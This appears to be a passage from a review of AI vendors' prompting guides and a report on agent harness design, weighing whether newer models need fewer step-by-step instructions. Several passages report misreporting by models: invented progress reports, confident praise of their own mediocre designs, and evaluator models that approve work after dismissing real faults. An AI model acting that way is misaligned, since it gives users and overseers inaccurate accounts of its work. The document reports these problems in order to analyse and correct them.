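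Anthropic gives similar advice in *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, which says that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for this one and can lower the quality of its output. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, says that a general request to think thoroughly often produces better reasoning than a plan written by a person. This advice fits Khan's mathematics tests, in which detailed rules helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5.

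### Methods and requirements

OpenAI's advice to cut instructions mainly concerns those that prescribe a method. In a prompt for Sophia's diary, a developer following this advice would drop "list the recurring events, draft the weeks in order, then reread each entry twice" but keep a requirement such as "every entry has at least 200 words, and the family visits the farmers' market every five weeks from week 10". The GPT-5.6 guide tells developers to keep supplying hard constraints and success criteria.

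OpenAI's advice on writing with GPT-5.5 also consists largely of requirements. One sample prompt names the audience and sets a 400-word limit. Another, for editing, tells the model to preserve a text's length, structure and genre before improving its style. For slides or marketing copy, OpenAI recommends that the prompt separate facts that need a source from wording the model may invent.

The distinction does not explain every cut. Claude Code's rule about comments described the finished code, not how to write it, and Anthropic removed it because it only approximated what users wanted. Anthropic still recommends examples as one of the most reliable ways to set the format, tone and structure of a text, despite its finding about examples of tool use. This advice is consistent with that finding if an example of a finished text mainly conveys a requirement and an example of a tool call mainly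 conveys a method.

Badly stated requirements can cause more trouble in a model that follows instructions closely. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in the files it can open, and that unclear or conflicting instructions may make it stop work early. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, a developer describes Fable as the first model whose work was limited by the developer's ability to clarify what they wanted. Planning ahead did not always solve this, because some questions came up only well into the work.

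### When more reasoning makes the output worse

Several recent models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. OpenAI warns that raising it on GPT-5.5 can lead to overthinking, unnecessary searches and worse output if the instructions conflict, the prompt does not make clear when to stop, or the model has open-ended access to tools. OpenAI recommends starting at medium effort and raising it only if tests show a measurable gain.

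Anthropic reports a similar problem with Claude Fable 5, which can overplan ambiguous tasks and, at higher effort, deliberate more than routine work needs. Anthropic suggests telling the model to act once it has enough information. But it also reports that higher effort often produces the most rigorous output and very good checking.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that, at the two highest effort settings, the model may draft much of a long document in its private reasoning and then write it again as the answer, which takes longer and uses more tokens. Anthropic recommends the next setting down for such requests, unless tests show that more effort improves quality. If developers use the highest settings, Anthropic suggests telling the model to use its reasoning for the structure and difficult decisions instead of a complete draft. The LongWriter-Zero researchers likewise thought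 that drafting whole paragraphs in advance added little.

Prompts have limited control over this reasoning. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.2, an instruction to answer directly did not stop the model from thinking at medium effort or above, so developers have to lower the effort setting instead.

None of these warnings comes with published scores, so they identify a risk without showing how often it occurs.

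### Advice on self-checking

Advice on self-checking varies more between models than advice on step-by-step instructions:

| Model | Advice to developers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Add a short self-check for high-risk answers, such as legal or financial ones |
| GPT-5.5 | Give the model tools to check its work, such as software tests or a rendered page to inspect |
| Claude Fable 5 | On long tasks, set regular checks and give them to separate copies of the model that start with a fresh context |
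| Claude Opus 5 | Remove instructions to verify, and separate verification steps |
| GPT-6 Astra | Match the amount of testing to the size of a coding change |

Anthropic generally advises asking a model for a final check against stated criteria, which it says catches errors reliably, especially in coding and mathematics. It makes an exception for Opus 5. According to its guide to that model, Opus 5 checks its work without being told to, extra instructions to do so make it check too much, and removing them saves tokens without lowering quality.

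The need for explicit checks therefore does not simply disappear as models improve. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* calls Fable 5 the company's most capable generally available model and says it tests its own results as it works. Anthropic still recommends separate checkers for it on long tasks, because they tend to do better than self-critique.

### Parts that a new model made unnecessary

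*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes how a scaffold at Anthropic changed over three Claude models. The scaffold was meant to build complete applications without human help.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Developers had dealt with this by clearing the context and giving written notes to a fresh copy of the model. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes as having become "dead weight".

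The scaffold for Opus 4.5 had a planner, a builder and an evaluator. The planner expanded a short request into a product specification, and the builder worked through it one feature at a time. After each stage, the evaluator clicked through the running program and reported faults. Rajasekaran kept the plan general because an error in a detailed plan could spread into everything built from it, as happens in the worked model of planning.

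Rajasekaran compared the scaffold with a single agent on a request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls. The scaffold's game was playable, but its run cost over 20 times as much.

When Opus 4.6 arrived, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into stages, and the builder still worked coherently for over two hours. He kept the planner, because without it the model built applications with fewer features, and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. While checking a music program, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

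Rajasekaran concluded that the evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. Opus 4.6 could do more tasks reliably alone, and the evaluator was unnecessary for those, which is an example of the ceiling effect. Rajasekaran first tried cutting back the whole scaffold at once, but the result performed worse than the original and made it hard to tell which parts mattered, so Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time.

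### Structure that developers kept or added

Rajasekaran's work on web design is closer to literary writing, because no test can determine whether a page looks good. Models confidently praised their own designs even when the quality was obviously mediocre. Making a separate evaluator skeptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work. The evaluator still needed several rounds of adjustment, because early versions identified real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work.

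The builder and the evaluator both received criteria for design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Over 5 to 15 rounds, the evaluator's scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last. The first versions, made before the evaluator gave any feedback, were already noticeably better than pages made without added prompting. RefineBench similarly found large gains from a checklist alone. A phrase about "museum quality" in Rajasekaran's criteria made the designs look more alike. Rajasekaran's observations are one developer's judgments, made without a blind comparison.

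Some parts of these systems became more useful as models improved. BrowseComp tests how well models find information on the web. When a search no longer fits in the context window, the model can summarize its earlier work and continue from the summary. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how large a budget Anthropic gave it for this. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The stronger models were presumably also better at searching, but Anthropic attributes the improvement to better choices about what to remember.

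Newer models also need some instructions of their own:

- **Finishing the task.** Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes describes its next step instead of carrying it out. Anthropic supplies two additions to the system prompt to prevent this.
- **Honest progress reports.** Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 to check each claim of progress against the results of its tools. In the company's tests, this nearly eliminated invented progress reports.
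- **Length.** Anthropic reports that the documents Opus 5 writes are often longer than those of earlier models, and suggests an instruction against padding.
- **Style.** GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists and tables and may repeat phrases across sessions. OpenAI offers sample prompts that ask for plain paragraphs and ban stock expressions.

Monitoring can also cause problems. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally cuts its work short, most often when the scaffold shows it how many tokens remain. Anthropic advises hiding this count where possible. A count of words written towards a target has a different purpose, but developers who add one should check that it doesn't also make the model stop early.

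### Weighing the companies' accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI sell these models, so they have a commercial interest in claiming that a new model needs less help. Rajasekaran's report that Claude was a poor evaluator without tuning is more credible in this respect because it is unfavorable to the product. Most of the measurements come from coding, where software tests can catch many faults that have no equivalent in prose. Neither company's guides give the test tasks or the number of runs, so it is unclear how small a loss Anthropic could have detected when it measured none.

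The reports also leave out a comparison needed to establish a trend. Let $V(m, p)$ be the score of model $m$ with prompt $p$. The gain from a long, detailed prompt over a short one is

$$G(m) = V(m, \text{long}) - V(m, \text{short}).$$

To show that detailed prompts help less as models improve, a company would need to report $G$ for an old model and a new one on the same tasks. Anthropic's result implies that $G$ is about zero for its newer models, and OpenAI's implies that $G$ is negative in its sample, but neither company gives a matching figure for earlier models. Shorter prompts might have helped the earlier models too, since repeated and contradictory instructions could hurt any model.

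The companies' decisions about their own products are stronger evidence than their advice. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep most of Claude Code's instructions if deleting them made the product worse. Two competitors also moved towards prescribing fewer steps while still asking for clear requirements. Detailed instructions about method have therefore probably become less useful for coding. The evidence for prose is much weaker, because neither company reports a test in which readers compared texts written with and without a plan or a review step.
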